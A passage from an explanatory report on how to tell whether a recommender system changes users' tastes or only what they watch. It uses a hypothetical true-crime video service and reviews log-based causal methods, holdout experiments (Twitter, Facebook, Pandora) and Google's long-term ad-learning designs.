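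Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that platforms retrain daily or even hourly, so their actions depend mainly on recent data, and that an analyst can add lasting interests to x as further measurements. That works if the log contains good measurements of them, but every added variable makes overlap harder. They test this trade-off on a simulated service with 2,000 users. A user rated an item one point higher if any of her last three recommendations had been on the same topic, so a correct analysis had to hold three steps of history fixed. With 751 steps of data on one user, 4 of the 27 possible histories never occurred together with the recommendation under study. Holding only one step fixed left no gaps, and for a recommender that kept learning it gave an estimated average rating of about 4.7, against a true value of 4.76. The estimate was further off for a recommender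 that had stopped learning. A slightly wrong model can thus do better than a correct one that needs data missing from the log, but an analyst with a real log has no true value to check the estimate against.

The model also assumes that effects are *additive*, so an extra true-crime title has the same effect on someone who loves the genre as on someone who dislikes it. The Netflix estimates described earlier suggest otherwise, since much of the gain came from showing titles to people who respond strongly to them. This failure is less serious because, according to the 2023 version, the general results extend beyond additive effects, though a single b could then hide large differences between viewers.

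The assumption of *independent shocks*, that each week's outside events are unrelated to those of other weeks, is the most problematic for the true-crime service. A trial can run for months. New testimony next week will draw back the same viewers the trial drew in last week, and those viewers also have more true crime in their feeds. The analyst would attribute some of the trial's effect to the feed, and so count part of the 6 points of natural shift as induced. The same error occurs if the service's staff promote true crime by hand while the trial is in the news. Cheng and colleagues say that a weaker assumption can replace full independence, but some restriction on the shocks remains necessary.

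Even if every assumption holds, steerability is an effect on what people *watch*. The small model assumed that viewing reveals taste. In real data, b would combine the two effects the service wants to tell apart: lasting changes in viewers (the 4 points) and viewing that rises only because more true crime is on the screen (the 5 points).

### When more watching cannot help

In the linear case, a longer record helped because the two explanations eventually predicted different viewing. Some pairs of explanations never predict different behaviour, so a longer record can't separate them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a different problem, in which an observer wants to know whether a user's choices reflect what is good for her or a bias in how she perceives her experiences.

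Their user chooses repeatedly among several options without knowing how often each one turns out well. She learns from experience and mostly picks what seems best so far. An unbiased user perceives each outcome correctly. A user with a *static* bias misperceives some outcomes at a fixed rate, whatever she believes about the option. If an option truly succeeds with probability m, and she perceives successes as successes with probability p and failures as successes with probability q, then to her it seems to succeed with probability

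p·m + q·(1 − m)

Suppose a viewer truly enjoys 40% of true-crime titles and remembers all of those as good, but also remembers a quarter of the disappointing ones as good. To her, 55% of true-crime titles seem good. Now suppose a second, unbiased viewer truly enjoys 55% of them, and differs from the first in the same way on every other option. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two viewers are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, however long an observer watches. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, machine-learning classifiers told the two apart with 50.0% accuracy, which is no better than chance.

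The result is different for confirmation bias that depends on what the user already believes. The surer this user is that an option is good, the more likely she is to perceive a failure as a success. An observer can intervene by making an option she trusts fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer reached 90% separation between the two kinds of user after 16 rounds if it also dictated their choices, and after 27 if it intervened only when they picked the option themselves. It is still unknown whether an observer could identify this kind of bias by watching alone.

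Biechy and colleagues study bias, not preference changes caused by an AI system, so their theorem does not prove that logs can never reveal such changes. Cheng and colleagues show that logs sometimes can. The form of Biechy and colleagues' argument still applies, though. If two hidden explanations give every sequence of actions the same probability, no statistical method can distinguish them, and the analyst needs another kind of data or an intervention.

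An intervention can separate the two explanations only if they predict different responses to it. Forced failures can leave a static bias as hard to detect as before, for example when the user never mistakes a failure for a success. On the video service, the explanations predict different results when the feed stops responding to viewers, so the useful intervention is to change the feed. This would also be kinder to viewers than forcing failures. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes.

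### Recording what the system predicted

If a service stores the predicted score behind each recommendation, an analyst can try to learn how the outcome depends separately on the viewer's history and on the score, and then estimate what would have happened under a different score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that stored scores are not enough for this. If the software always gives the same score to the same history, the analyst cannot separate the score's effect from the history's, just as the feed in the linear example added no information beyond the taste. In the paper's experiments, including the score as an input in such a case made forecasts for a new model worse.

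The paper describes three conditions under which stored scores do help. The simplest is randomness in the scores, such as noise an organization adds to protect privacy. The analyst can then compare people who have the same history but received different scores. If the noise is small, she learns only about scores close to the ones the system already gives.

Another possibility is that the scoring model is more complicated than the way people would behave without it. Suppose the feed rule in the small model had no memory but was slightly curved, u = 0.5·x + 0.01·x². Next week's taste would be

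a·x + b·u = (a + 0.5·b)·x + 0.01·b·x²

If next week's taste would be a linear function of this week's taste without the feed, any curve in that relationship must come from the feed. An analyst who finds a coefficient of 0.008 on x² divides it by 0.01 and gets b = 0.8. The paper argues that modern prediction models are often complicated enough for this to work. The method's weak point is its assumption that taste persists linearly. If strong tastes naturally persist more than weak ones, the relationship would curve even without the feed, and the analyst would mistake that curve for the feed's influence.

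Cut-offs also help. Suppose the service adds a true-crime row to the home screen of every viewer whose score is above 0.70. Viewers at 0.699 and 0.701 are nearly identical, but only those at 0.701 get the row. A jump in viewing at the cut-off is good evidence that the row caused it, as long as nothing else changes there. The jump measures the effect on viewers near the cut-off. Applying it to devoted fans or to people who hate the genre requires assuming that the row affects everyone alike.

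All three methods assume that predictions change outcomes but not the histories the system predicts from. This assumption suits a bank that scores each applicant once. On a video service, this week's outcome is part of next week's history, so the methods apply most directly to a single round of recommendations. *Anticipating Performativity* advises using such estimates for small updates to a model, because a large change depends more on unchecked assumptions.

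### The experiments that a random system runs by itself

Many services already make some choices at random when they test new versions, try out unfamiliar items to learn about them, or draw from a list of suitable titles. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) describe each such choice as a *micro experiment* on one person. They show that the experiment becomes usable if the service also logs an item that the system could have shown the person but did not, and how likely that item was to be shown relative to the one she saw.

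Suppose the software narrows a viewer's options to a true-crime series and a comedy and picks one by the equivalent of a coin flip. The analyst gathers all the viewers for whom it considered one title of each kind. She then compares those who got the true crime, with comedy as the alternative, with those who got the comedy, with true crime as the alternative:

effect = average outcome (true crime shown, comedy not) − average outcome (comedy shown, true crime not)

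The software may well have paired a true-crime title with a comedy mostly for people who like dark stories. But chance alone determined which title each of them saw, so both groups contain the same proportion of such people, apart from random variation. The analyst doesn't need to know who they are or why the software picked those two titles, which is the advantage over comparing viewers with similar histories. If the odds were uneven, she corrects for that with weights. For example, if the software shows the true-crime title nine times out of ten, she counts each viewer who got the comedy nine times as much as one who got the true crime.

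The alternative has to be an item that the system could have shown by chance. If the software always shows the title with the highest score, the runner-up could never have been shown, so the comparison fails for lack of overlap even if the service logs the runner-up. According to Athey and colleagues, services often log the items that reached a final round of ranking, but rarely the probability of showing each one. With a chatbot, an analyst can often create the missing data afterwards by sending the same prompt to the same version of the model repeatedly and recording the other answers it gives.

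The estimate describes what would happen if the service always chose the true-crime title over the comedy in such pairs. It doesn't isolate the effect of genre, because the true-crime titles may also be newer, longer or better advertised than the comedies they compete with. It also leaves out viewers for whom both candidates were always true crime, who may be the ones whose tastes the feed has changed most.

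For the 4 points of lasting change, the larger difficulty is that each draw concerns a single item. The analyst could measure viewing six months later, but all the later draws add noise, and one title among hundreds will usually have a tiny effect by then, although the bedtime clips on the Chinese video platform show that lasting changes can sometimes follow a single exposure. A taste that needs months of steady exposure to form might not show up. Over a year, chance gives most viewers a similar mixture of titles, so hardly anyone in the log has had a year of the alternative feed.

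### Checking logs against experiments

Every method so far depends on assumptions that the log can't fully confirm. One way to find out how much this matters is to run an experiment, estimate the same effect from non-experimental data, and compare the results. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of advertising measurement, traces this approach to LaLonde, who used it to study a job-training programme in 1986.

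Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report an unusually large experiment. From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned some of its listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. The data cover almost 35 million people. Average advertising ranged from 2.7 ads an hour in the lightest group to 5.0 in the heaviest. The researchers then applied standard methods for estimating causal effects from non-experimental data to the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose advertising Pandora had not changed.

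| Method | Change in hours listened per extra ad per hour | Change in days active per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Regression with controls for earlier listening, age and postcode | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Instrumental variable | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners before and after | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The before-and-after method covers only people who were already listening in May 2014. For them, the experiment measured effects of −2.3% on hours and −2.1% on days. The before-and-after estimate was close to the experimental figure for days but nearly three times the experimental figure for hours.

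Much of the error in hours probably came from a loop like the one in a recommender. Advertisers limit how often one person can hear a campaign, so someone who listens all day runs out of available ads and hears fewer per hour. In the data, this looks as if hearing fewer ads per hour made her listen longer. Comparing each listener with her own past does not remove this problem, because her ads per hour still depend on how much she listens.

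Adding controls, which are meant to reduce such errors, made the estimate worse. Goli and colleagues suggest that the controls may have removed some of the harmless variation in advertising along with the harmful kind. The researchers also tried an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. They used the average advertising for people of the same age group in the same region, which depends on what advertisers want to buy. It predicted each listener's advertising very well, which is the part of the requirement that a statistician can test. It still gave the worst estimate, probably because people of the same age have different listening habits in different places. An analyst without the experiment would have seen two respected corrections increase the estimate, and might have concluded that the simple regression's estimate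 was too small.

The experiment showed that heavier advertising increased paid subscriptions to the version without ads. In the ordinary data, even the direction was wrong, because heavier advertising went with fewer subscriptions. The wrong conclusion would have seemed plausible, since people who hear more ads might use the service less and never become attached to it.

The Pandora trial is strong evidence against trusting an adjusted comparison when nobody knows why the treatment varied. It is weaker evidence against the methods of Cheng and colleagues or Athey and colleagues, because those rely on particular sources of variation and the trial did not test them. The trial also concerns advertising and listening, and hours of listening are easier to measure than tastes.

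*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed predicting long-term effects from short-term behaviour. Most expected predictions learned from ordinary data to be confounded. For example, people with more free time use a service more both now and later. But participants from two organizations reported that such predictions usually led to the same decisions about launching a feature as the long-term results did. Knowing whether an effect is good or bad can be enough for a launch decision, but dividing 15 points into 6, 4 and 5 requires the sizes to be right. An error as large as the before-and-after error at Pandora would turn the 4 points into more than 11.

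A model of Netflix viewing did much better in a comparable check. Zielnicki and colleagues used ordinary data to estimate the effect of recommendations, but they knew what information the recommender used about each viewer and title, and that it tried out some titles at random. They held the recommender's information fixed and treated the remaining variation in recommendations as chance. To test the result, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, it recommended one category more often, such as films or unscripted shows, and recommended randomly chosen titles outside that category less often.

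When some titles lose viewers because Netflix recommends them less, part of that viewing moves to other titles and part leaves Netflix altogether. The researchers compared the model's predictions of these shares with the measured shares. The two had a correlation of 0.86, and the model accounted for 73% of the variation in the measured shares. When the researchers estimated the model from randomized data instead, the effects of recommendations were much the same.

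The difference from Pandora is probably due more to the source of the variation than to the sophistication of the model. The Netflix analysts knew the recommender's inputs and knew that its choices were partly random, while the Pandora analysts had to guess why some people heard more ads. An outside researcher who had the Netflix log but not the recommender's inputs would be closer to the position of the Pandora analysts.

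The Netflix experiment tested what people watch when the service changes which titles are prominent. It lasted five weeks, which is too short to test whether a year of recommendations changes what people like. At Pandora, the effect of extra advertising kept growing for more than a year, and a trial of a month or two could have found only a third of the effect.

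## Keeping a randomly chosen group away from the system

Pandora could measure the effect of 21 months of heavier advertising because it had randomly chosen who would hear it. A video service can test its recommender the same way. It gives a randomly chosen group of viewers the baseline feed for a year or more, while everyone else uses the recommender as usual. Engineers call the first group a holdout. News, seasons and new releases affect both groups alike, so if the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the recommender is the likely cause. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how the recommender works or how long tastes last.

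### Setting up a holdout

The service first chooses what unit to assign at random. Individual accounts are the easiest unit and give the most precise result for a given number of people. But people who share a television also share its home screen, so a video service would do better to assign whole households. If viewers influence each other across households, it may have to assign whole towns or regions.

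The random draw should happen before anyone has used the recommender. Viewers who have had it for a year keep whatever tastes it gave them, so taking it away measures the effect of removal, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. Facebook avoids this problem in an advertising holdout it has run since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook gives each new user an ID number and applies a formula to it that works like a lottery. Half a percent of users see no ads in their newsfeed and never have. New users keep joining both groups, replacing those who leave.

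Next, the service chooses a baseline feed for the held-out group. In the true-crime example, held-out viewers browse the same catalogue as everyone else, in an order that doesn't depend on what anyone has watched. The price, search box and new releases should be the same for both groups, or the comparison will include those differences too.

The holdout needs to be larger to detect a smaller effect and to last longer if the effect appears slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical industry experiments last from three days to three months, which is short for studying a taste that takes months to form.

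The service should state which outcomes it will compare before it sees any results, because a few of the hundreds of things it could measure will differ between the groups by chance. Reasonable measures can also lead to different conclusions. Facebook users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time there than users who saw none. But the two groups valued Facebook about equally when Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered them between $5 and $100 to give it up for a month, and actually paid some of those who accepted. The median user wanted $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a gap that chance could easily explain. Anyone who looked only at time spent might have concluded that ads made Facebook less valuable to its users.

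Finally, the service records who leaves each group and when.

### Six points and nine points

Suppose the viewers in the example all joined in January, and the service assigned them to the two groups before they saw their first screen. In the first few days, while the recommender still had no data on them, both groups chose true crime 20% of the time.

| | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
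| Viewers with the recommender | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Holdout | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 9 points | 9 points |

The holdout group's 6-point shift would have happened without the recommender. The recommender caused the other 9 points. Because the service assigned viewers at random, it could have found the 9-point effect from the December figures alone. It needs the January figures to measure the 6-point natural shift and to check whether the groups started out alike.

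The 9 points still combine the 4 points of lasting change with the 5 that come from the feed, and separating them takes another experiment. If studios released more true crime during the year, part of the 6-point rise may come from a larger selection rather than a stronger taste.

### How many people it takes

An experiment should usually have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (its significance level). This requires the chosen difference to be at least 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. Using the same multiple, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that their survey of 53,083 people could have detected a gap of $3.18 a month.

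If each person makes one choice, the standard error of a share p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the exposed group is so large that its own error is negligible, the holdout needs

n = 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 1-point difference near 26%, that is

n = 2.8² × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.01² ≈ 15,100.

Two groups of equal size would need about 30,000 people each. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required size of the holdout, so detecting half a point would take a holdout of about 60,000.

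Fewer than 200 people would be enough to detect the 9-point gap in the example, but the margin of error would be more than 6 points. With 15,100 people, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, small enough to distinguish a 9-point gap from one of 8 or 10. Equally precise figures for teenagers would require roughly that many teenagers.

Recording more choices per person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's choices tend to be alike. If r is the correlation between two choices by the same person, recording k choices from each person multiplies the number of people needed by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With 20 choices per person and a correlation of 0.3, the holdout needs about 5,100 people, compared with 755 if the choices were unrelated.

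### Twitter's holdout

Twitter, now X, began a holdout in 2016, when it introduced machine learning to rank posts in the home timeline, its main feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports that Twitter chose 1% of accounts worldwide at random and kept them on the old timeline, which showed posts and reposts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. It chose another 4% as a comparison group with the ranked timeline. Twitter assigned existing accounts at the start and later ones when they were created, and the assignments were permanent. According to The Conversation, the holdout had 11,617,373 users and the comparison group 46,470,596. Many of the accounts were dormant or automated, and nearly 2 million in the holdout were active each day.

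Some users in the comparison group switched to the newest-first timeline, which Twitter's phone apps allowed, but the analysis still counted them in their original group. This was the right choice, because dropping them would have left a group that particularly liked ranking. The holdout group still received personalized search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, so the comparison measures the effect of ranking the home timeline with the rest of Twitter's personalization in place for both groups.

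Between April and August 2020, Huszár and colleagues counted how many people in each group encountered posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. A post counted as encountered if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Posts from every major party reached more people on ranked timelines, and some parties' audiences were more than three times as large. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. In Canada, ranking raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

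The published study measured what people saw, but not whether their preferences changed. A Canadian whose timeline contained more Conservative posts may have come to like the party more, less or the same. Twitter could have tested this by asking both groups the same questions about their views after four years.

*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) also measured exposure, using data from November 2021 to compare how often users with and without ranked timelines saw insults and other borderline abuse. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw on ranked timelines, but those people saw more posts overall, and so more abuse in total. A video service could similarly miss an increase in true crime viewing if it recorded only the genre's share of viewing and not the hours.

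### One month and two years at Facebook

The formulas that rank posts on social networks often combine predictions of what users will click on with terms for quality, which can, for example, lower the score of clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a holdout in which Facebook removed some of these quality terms for a random group of users. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

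A company that stopped the test after a month could have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity. Perhaps people click on clickbait at first and later tire of a feed full of it, but the result doesn't establish this. The public evidence is limited. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year finding from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the eventual decline was. YouTube reported a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout.

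Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. Most participants in the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues reported in August 2026 did not consider them a widespread problem, and thought they were overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. Participants named some exceptions, including changes to content quality, and Facebook's holdout was one of their examples.

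The workshop's conclusion is less reassuring for the true-crime service. Sigerson and colleagues excluded methods for measuring the combined effect of many changes, such as everything a company does to its recommender in six months. A holdout from the whole recommender measures that kind of effect. The available long experiments are also an unusual selection, because companies tend to end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. A short test is therefore a reasonable guide to whether one ordinary change will help or hurt, but poor evidence of how a year of using a recommender affects people.

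### When the system reaches the holdout anyway

Held-out viewers may be influenced by a recommender they never use. Their friends talk about series it recommended, and studios make more of what it promotes. These spillovers usually make the groups more alike. Huszár and colleagues point out that held-out Twitter users still saw posts that people with ranked timelines had shared, so the study probably underestimates the effect of ranking.

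Suppose true crime's share would have risen only to 23% if nobody had the recommender, but conversation and new titles raise it to 26% in the holdout. The recommender is then responsible for 12 of the 15 points, and the other 3 would have come without it. Comparison with the holdout still puts 9 points down to the recommender and 6 to other causes. The 9-point figure is correct for one viewer who wants to know what would happen if she alone gave up the recommender, but a service considering switching it off for everyone needs the 12-point figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same distinction about their own result, which applies to one Facebook user who stops seeing ads while everyone else still sees them.

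To reduce spillovers, the service can assign people who influence one another to the same group, for example by region, but this requires a much larger experiment. If m is the number of people in a region and r is the correlation between two residents' choices, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With regions of 10,000 people and a correlation of only 0.001, the holdout grows from 15,100 people to about 166,000. Even then, regional assignment won't stop influence through studios, which make titles for the whole market.

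### When people leave

Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for a long time. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the effects lasted for months or years. A service should therefore expect more people to leave the holdout than the exposed group.

Suppose a fifth of the holdout group cancels during the year because they can't find enough true crime, and would have chosen it 40% of the time in December had they stayed. The people who remain choose it 22.5% of the time, since 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 26. An analyst who studies only those people will report that 2.5 points of the change were natural and 12.5 were due to the system.

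A larger holdout would only make the wrong figure more precise. It would help to find out what the people who left would watch, perhaps by paying some of them to return for an evening and choose something. If the service can learn nothing about them, it can still calculate that the holdout's true share would be 18% if none of them would have chosen true crime and 38% if all of them would have. That range is too wide to be useful, so it is worth choosing a baseline that people will tolerate.

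In Facebook's advertising holdout, departures were much less of a problem. The median person in each group had been a user for more than 11 years, and the medians differed by only 11 days. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the effect of adding enough long-standing users to the no-ads group to remove this difference. The groups did not differ significantly, even when the added users were all assumed to place the lowest possible value on Facebook, or all the highest. Uneven response to the survey was a separate problem. Among people who saw the invitation, 3.1% of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for who responded.

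Users leaving can also make an early result misleading. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service where people keep arriving, and leave sooner if its recommendations are poor. A new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations from 25% to about 44% for users the old one served badly, and lowers it from 75% to about 70% for users it served well. At first, three quarters of users are in the well-served group, so the average rises from 62.5% to 63.7% and an immediate test favours the new algorithm. But well-served users now leave sooner and the others stay longer, so the average eventually settles at about 61%, lower than before the change.

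The same process could raise true crime's share of viewing without changing anyone's taste, if the recommender kept true-crime fans on the service and drove other people away. To guard against this, the service can follow everyone it originally assigned, including those who leave, and report later arrivals separately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided Facebook users into thirds by length of membership and found no significant effect of ads in any third.

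### When the baseline ages

A holdout that lasts for years compares a fixed feed with a changing one. Twitter's ranked timeline in 2020 was different from the one it had launched in 2016, partly because Twitter used the differences between its two groups to improve ranking. The gap between the groups reflects the whole series of versions, so nobody can attribute it to the latest one. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

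The baseline can also deteriorate. If a video service keeps its holdout on last year's software without maintaining it, the old recommender may handle new titles badly, and the gap will grow because of neglect. A simple rule for ordering the catalogue is easier to maintain. The service can record the date of every change to the recommender and start a new holdout each year from that year's new customers. It can then see whether people who joined under the newer version diverge from their holdout faster than earlier customers did from theirs.

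Few companies publish such results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and submit the experiments to an independent audit.

### When one group's data train the other group's feed

Suppose the held-out viewers still get last year's recommender, but the service retrains it every night on everyone's choices. Viewers exposed to the new recommender choose more true crime, the old recommender learns from those choices, and soon it shows more true crime to the held-out viewers too. The gap between the groups narrows even though the new recommender's influence has spread.

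Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and found it in a large test on a global recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* gives the example of an algorithm that promotes recent posts. Its users produce a lot of data about recent posts, and the competing algorithm learns from that data too.

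One remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data, but an algorithm for a 1% holdout would then have about a hundredth of the data and could perform worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues also simulated designs that assign clusters of users together or divide the catalogue as well as the users. Each design reduced the bias but created new problems.

A baseline that doesn't learn from any viewer's behavior avoids the problem. But the service has to check every part of the screen, because even a "most watched" row would show the holdout group what the exposed viewers prefer.

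Data from the holdout can also influence the exposed group's feed. Twitter did not train its ranking models on held-out users' data. But it regularly tested the models' predictions on those users and considered the results when deciding which features to launch, so the holdout still influenced the system it was meant to evaluate.

### Who bears the cost

If a recommender is good for people, the holdout goes without it for a year or more. If a holdout removes a protection, as Facebook's did, its members may see extra clickbait for two years. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also runs holdouts in which it delays action against content that breaks its rules. It delays action for at most seven days, and not at all for severe violations such as child exploitation. These limits protect users, but they also prevent such a holdout from measuring changes that take a year to appear.

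If the recommender is bad for people, the people harmed are the much larger group who use it. They would have used it without the experiment too, but the company now has evidence of the harm. The company should therefore decide in advance what result would make it end the trial and change the feed for everyone.

Twitter had its legal and privacy teams review its study instead of asking an independent ethics board. They decided that users needed no additional notice or opportunity to consent. The company reasoned that it had created the holdout to improve its product, not for research. No independent ethics board reviewed the Facebook advertising study either.

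Telling people about a holdout and letting them leave it would be fairer, but it would complicate the analysis. Suppose a third of the held-out viewers switch to the recommender and respond to it like everyone else. The holdout's share of true crime rises from 26% to 29%, and the measured gap falls from 9 points to 6. The analyst should still count the people who switched as part of the holdout, as Twitter did with those who turned ranking off. She can then divide the 6 points by the two thirds who stayed on the baseline, which gives the original 9. This works if assignment to the holdout affects viewers only through the feed they use. The result describes the people who were willing to stay on the baseline.

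## Telling a changed user from a changed feed

The 9-point gap between the exposed viewers (35%) and the holdout (26%) may reflect a change in what the exposed viewers like after a year of seeing a different feed. But they are also still choosing from a different feed, which could produce a gap even if their preferences had not changed. To separate the two effects, the service has to show both groups the same feed.

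### Swapping the feeds

The service picks some exposed viewers at random and gives them the holdout's feed for a test period of, say, two weeks. Both groups now see the same catalogue in the same order, so any gap beyond chance comes from what the viewers experienced before. The exposed viewers choose true crime 30% of the time, against the holdout's 26%. So 4 points of the original 9-point gap come from a change in the viewers, while the other 5 disappeared when their feed was replaced. With 15,100 people in each group and one choice per person, the margin of error on the 4 points is about 1 point.

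The swap works because the holdout's feed ignores viewing history. If the holdout used last year's recommender instead, it would recommend more true crime to the exposed viewers, whose histories contain a year of it, and the groups would still see different feeds. Saved lists and followed accounts can also carry the old feed's influence into the test.

The size of the gap may also depend on how long the test runs. In the first few days, viewers who miss their old feed may search for true crime, which would inflate the gap. Over several months, their tastes may drift back towards the holdout's. Before concluding that the 4-point gap is lasting, the service should keep some of these viewers on the holdout's feed for longer and check whether it persists.

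The service could also reverse the test by giving holdout viewers the personalized feeds it built for similar exposed viewers. Suppose the holdout viewers then choose true crime 29% of the time.

| | On the holdout's feed | On the exposed viewers' feeds | Difference due to the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout viewers | 26% | 29% | 3 points |
| Exposed viewers | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Difference due to the viewers | 4 points | 6 points | |

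This test attributes 6 points to the viewers and 3 to the feed. The total is still 9, and both splits are valid. A screen full of true crime tempts people more if they have already acquired a taste for it, so 2 of the points appear only when both the viewer and the feed have changed. This test counts those 2 points under the viewers, and the other counts them under the feed. The 4-point figure is the right one for a service that wants to know what would remain if it switched the recommender off. The 6-point figure measures how much the past year affects what people choose on the current feed.

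### Google's experiments on advertising

Google has a similar problem with the ads on its search pages. If it shows more ads, clicks change at once because the page is different, and may change again over the following months as people learn to ignore ads or to notice them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang call these slow changes ads blindness and ads sightedness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

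The Google team could not measure the learning in an ordinary long test from the drift in the gap between the two groups. Seasons and other software updates also move the gap, often by more than the learning does, and no statistical model the team tried could correct for them. So the team added a *post-period* to the experiment. For some months one group gets the new version of the page and another gets the old one, and then both get the old one. Since everybody now sees the same page, a difference in clicking has to come from the groups' different pasts. A similar comparison before the test shows whether the groups started out alike. The feed swap on the video service, from the recommender to the holdout's feed, is a post-period test.

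A post-period can measure users' learning only after the treatment ends, which can take months. With the *cookie-cookie-day* design, Google can measure it every day. (A cookie is a small file that a website uses to recognize a browser, and Google uses it as a stand-in for a person.) One group of cookies gets the new version throughout. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool of cookies that normally get the old version, and gives it the new version for that day only. Both groups see the new version that day, but after months of the experiment, the first group has far more experience with it. The difference between the groups each day shows the learning as it happens.

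Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along the curve

learning after time t = α(1 − e^(−βt))

Here α is the eventual change, which is negative if people learn to ignore ads, and β is the speed of that change. The eventual change varied across the ten experiments, but a single speed fitted them all reasonably well. Behaviour took many months to settle, as Goli and colleagues also found at Pandora. An average curve can also hide differences between people. On LinkedIn, members with different levels of activity adapted differently to ads in the feed.

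*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that both blindness and sightedness were driven by the quality of the ads a person had previously seen or clicked. Quality here means how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. The Google team takes this as support for the method, since a quirk of long-lived cookies would be unlikely to vary with ad quality. That seems right, though the evidence rests on few observations, because each observation is a study of about three months. The team also found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict.

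Google later halved the number of search ads on phones over two years. Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (2017) quotes the Google paper's account of one step, which Google extended to another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks. Compared with a group that kept the old ad load, each tenth's click rate on ads jumped at once and then kept climbing. The jump came from better ads on the page, while the climb, and the higher click rates in groups that started earlier, came from people paying more attention to ads. Gwern complains that the Google paper leaves out how the change affected the number of people who stayed and how much they searched.

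A simpler method needs no extra groups. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) take an ordinary test at Microsoft and subtract the initial gap between the groups from the later gap. They count the growth as user learning, meaning a change in how people respond because of earlier exposure. They warn that the method will also count anything else that alters the effect over time, such as the season. On the true-crime service, the gap grew from 0 to 9 points over the year, so this method would count all 9 points as user learning, even though the changed feed caused 5 of them.

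### When the system has learned too

The cookie-cookie-day design is subject to a smaller version of the same error on a personalized service. Both groups get the same software on the same day, but what it shows depends on each person's history, and only one group's history includes months of the new version.

Suppose a film service starts labelling award winners. Viewers watch film A, an award winner, 5% of the time when the service recommends it without a label and 20% of the time with one. They watch film B, which has won nothing, 10% of the time whether or not the service uses labels. The recommender has data on how the long-exposed group responds to labels, so it recommends A to them, and they watch it 20% of the time. Its data on the fresh group comes only from the days without labels, when B did better, so it recommends B to them, and they watch it 10% of the time. The experiment counts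 this 10-point difference as user learning, although nobody in either group has learned anything.

To avoid this, the analyst has to divide the total effect into three parts. Write Y(feed, viewers) for the share of true crime that given viewers choose from a given feed. The viewers are either V₀, as they would be without the recommender, or V₁, as they are after a year with it. There are three feeds. F₀ is the holdout's feed, F₁ is what the recommender would show on the basis of a holdout viewer's history, and F₂ is what it shows on the basis of an exposed viewer's history. Then, with invented figures,

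direct effect = Y(F₁, V₀) − Y(F₀, V₀) = 28 − 26 = 2 points

user learning effect = Y(F₁, V₁) − Y(F₁, V₀) = 32 − 28 = 4 points

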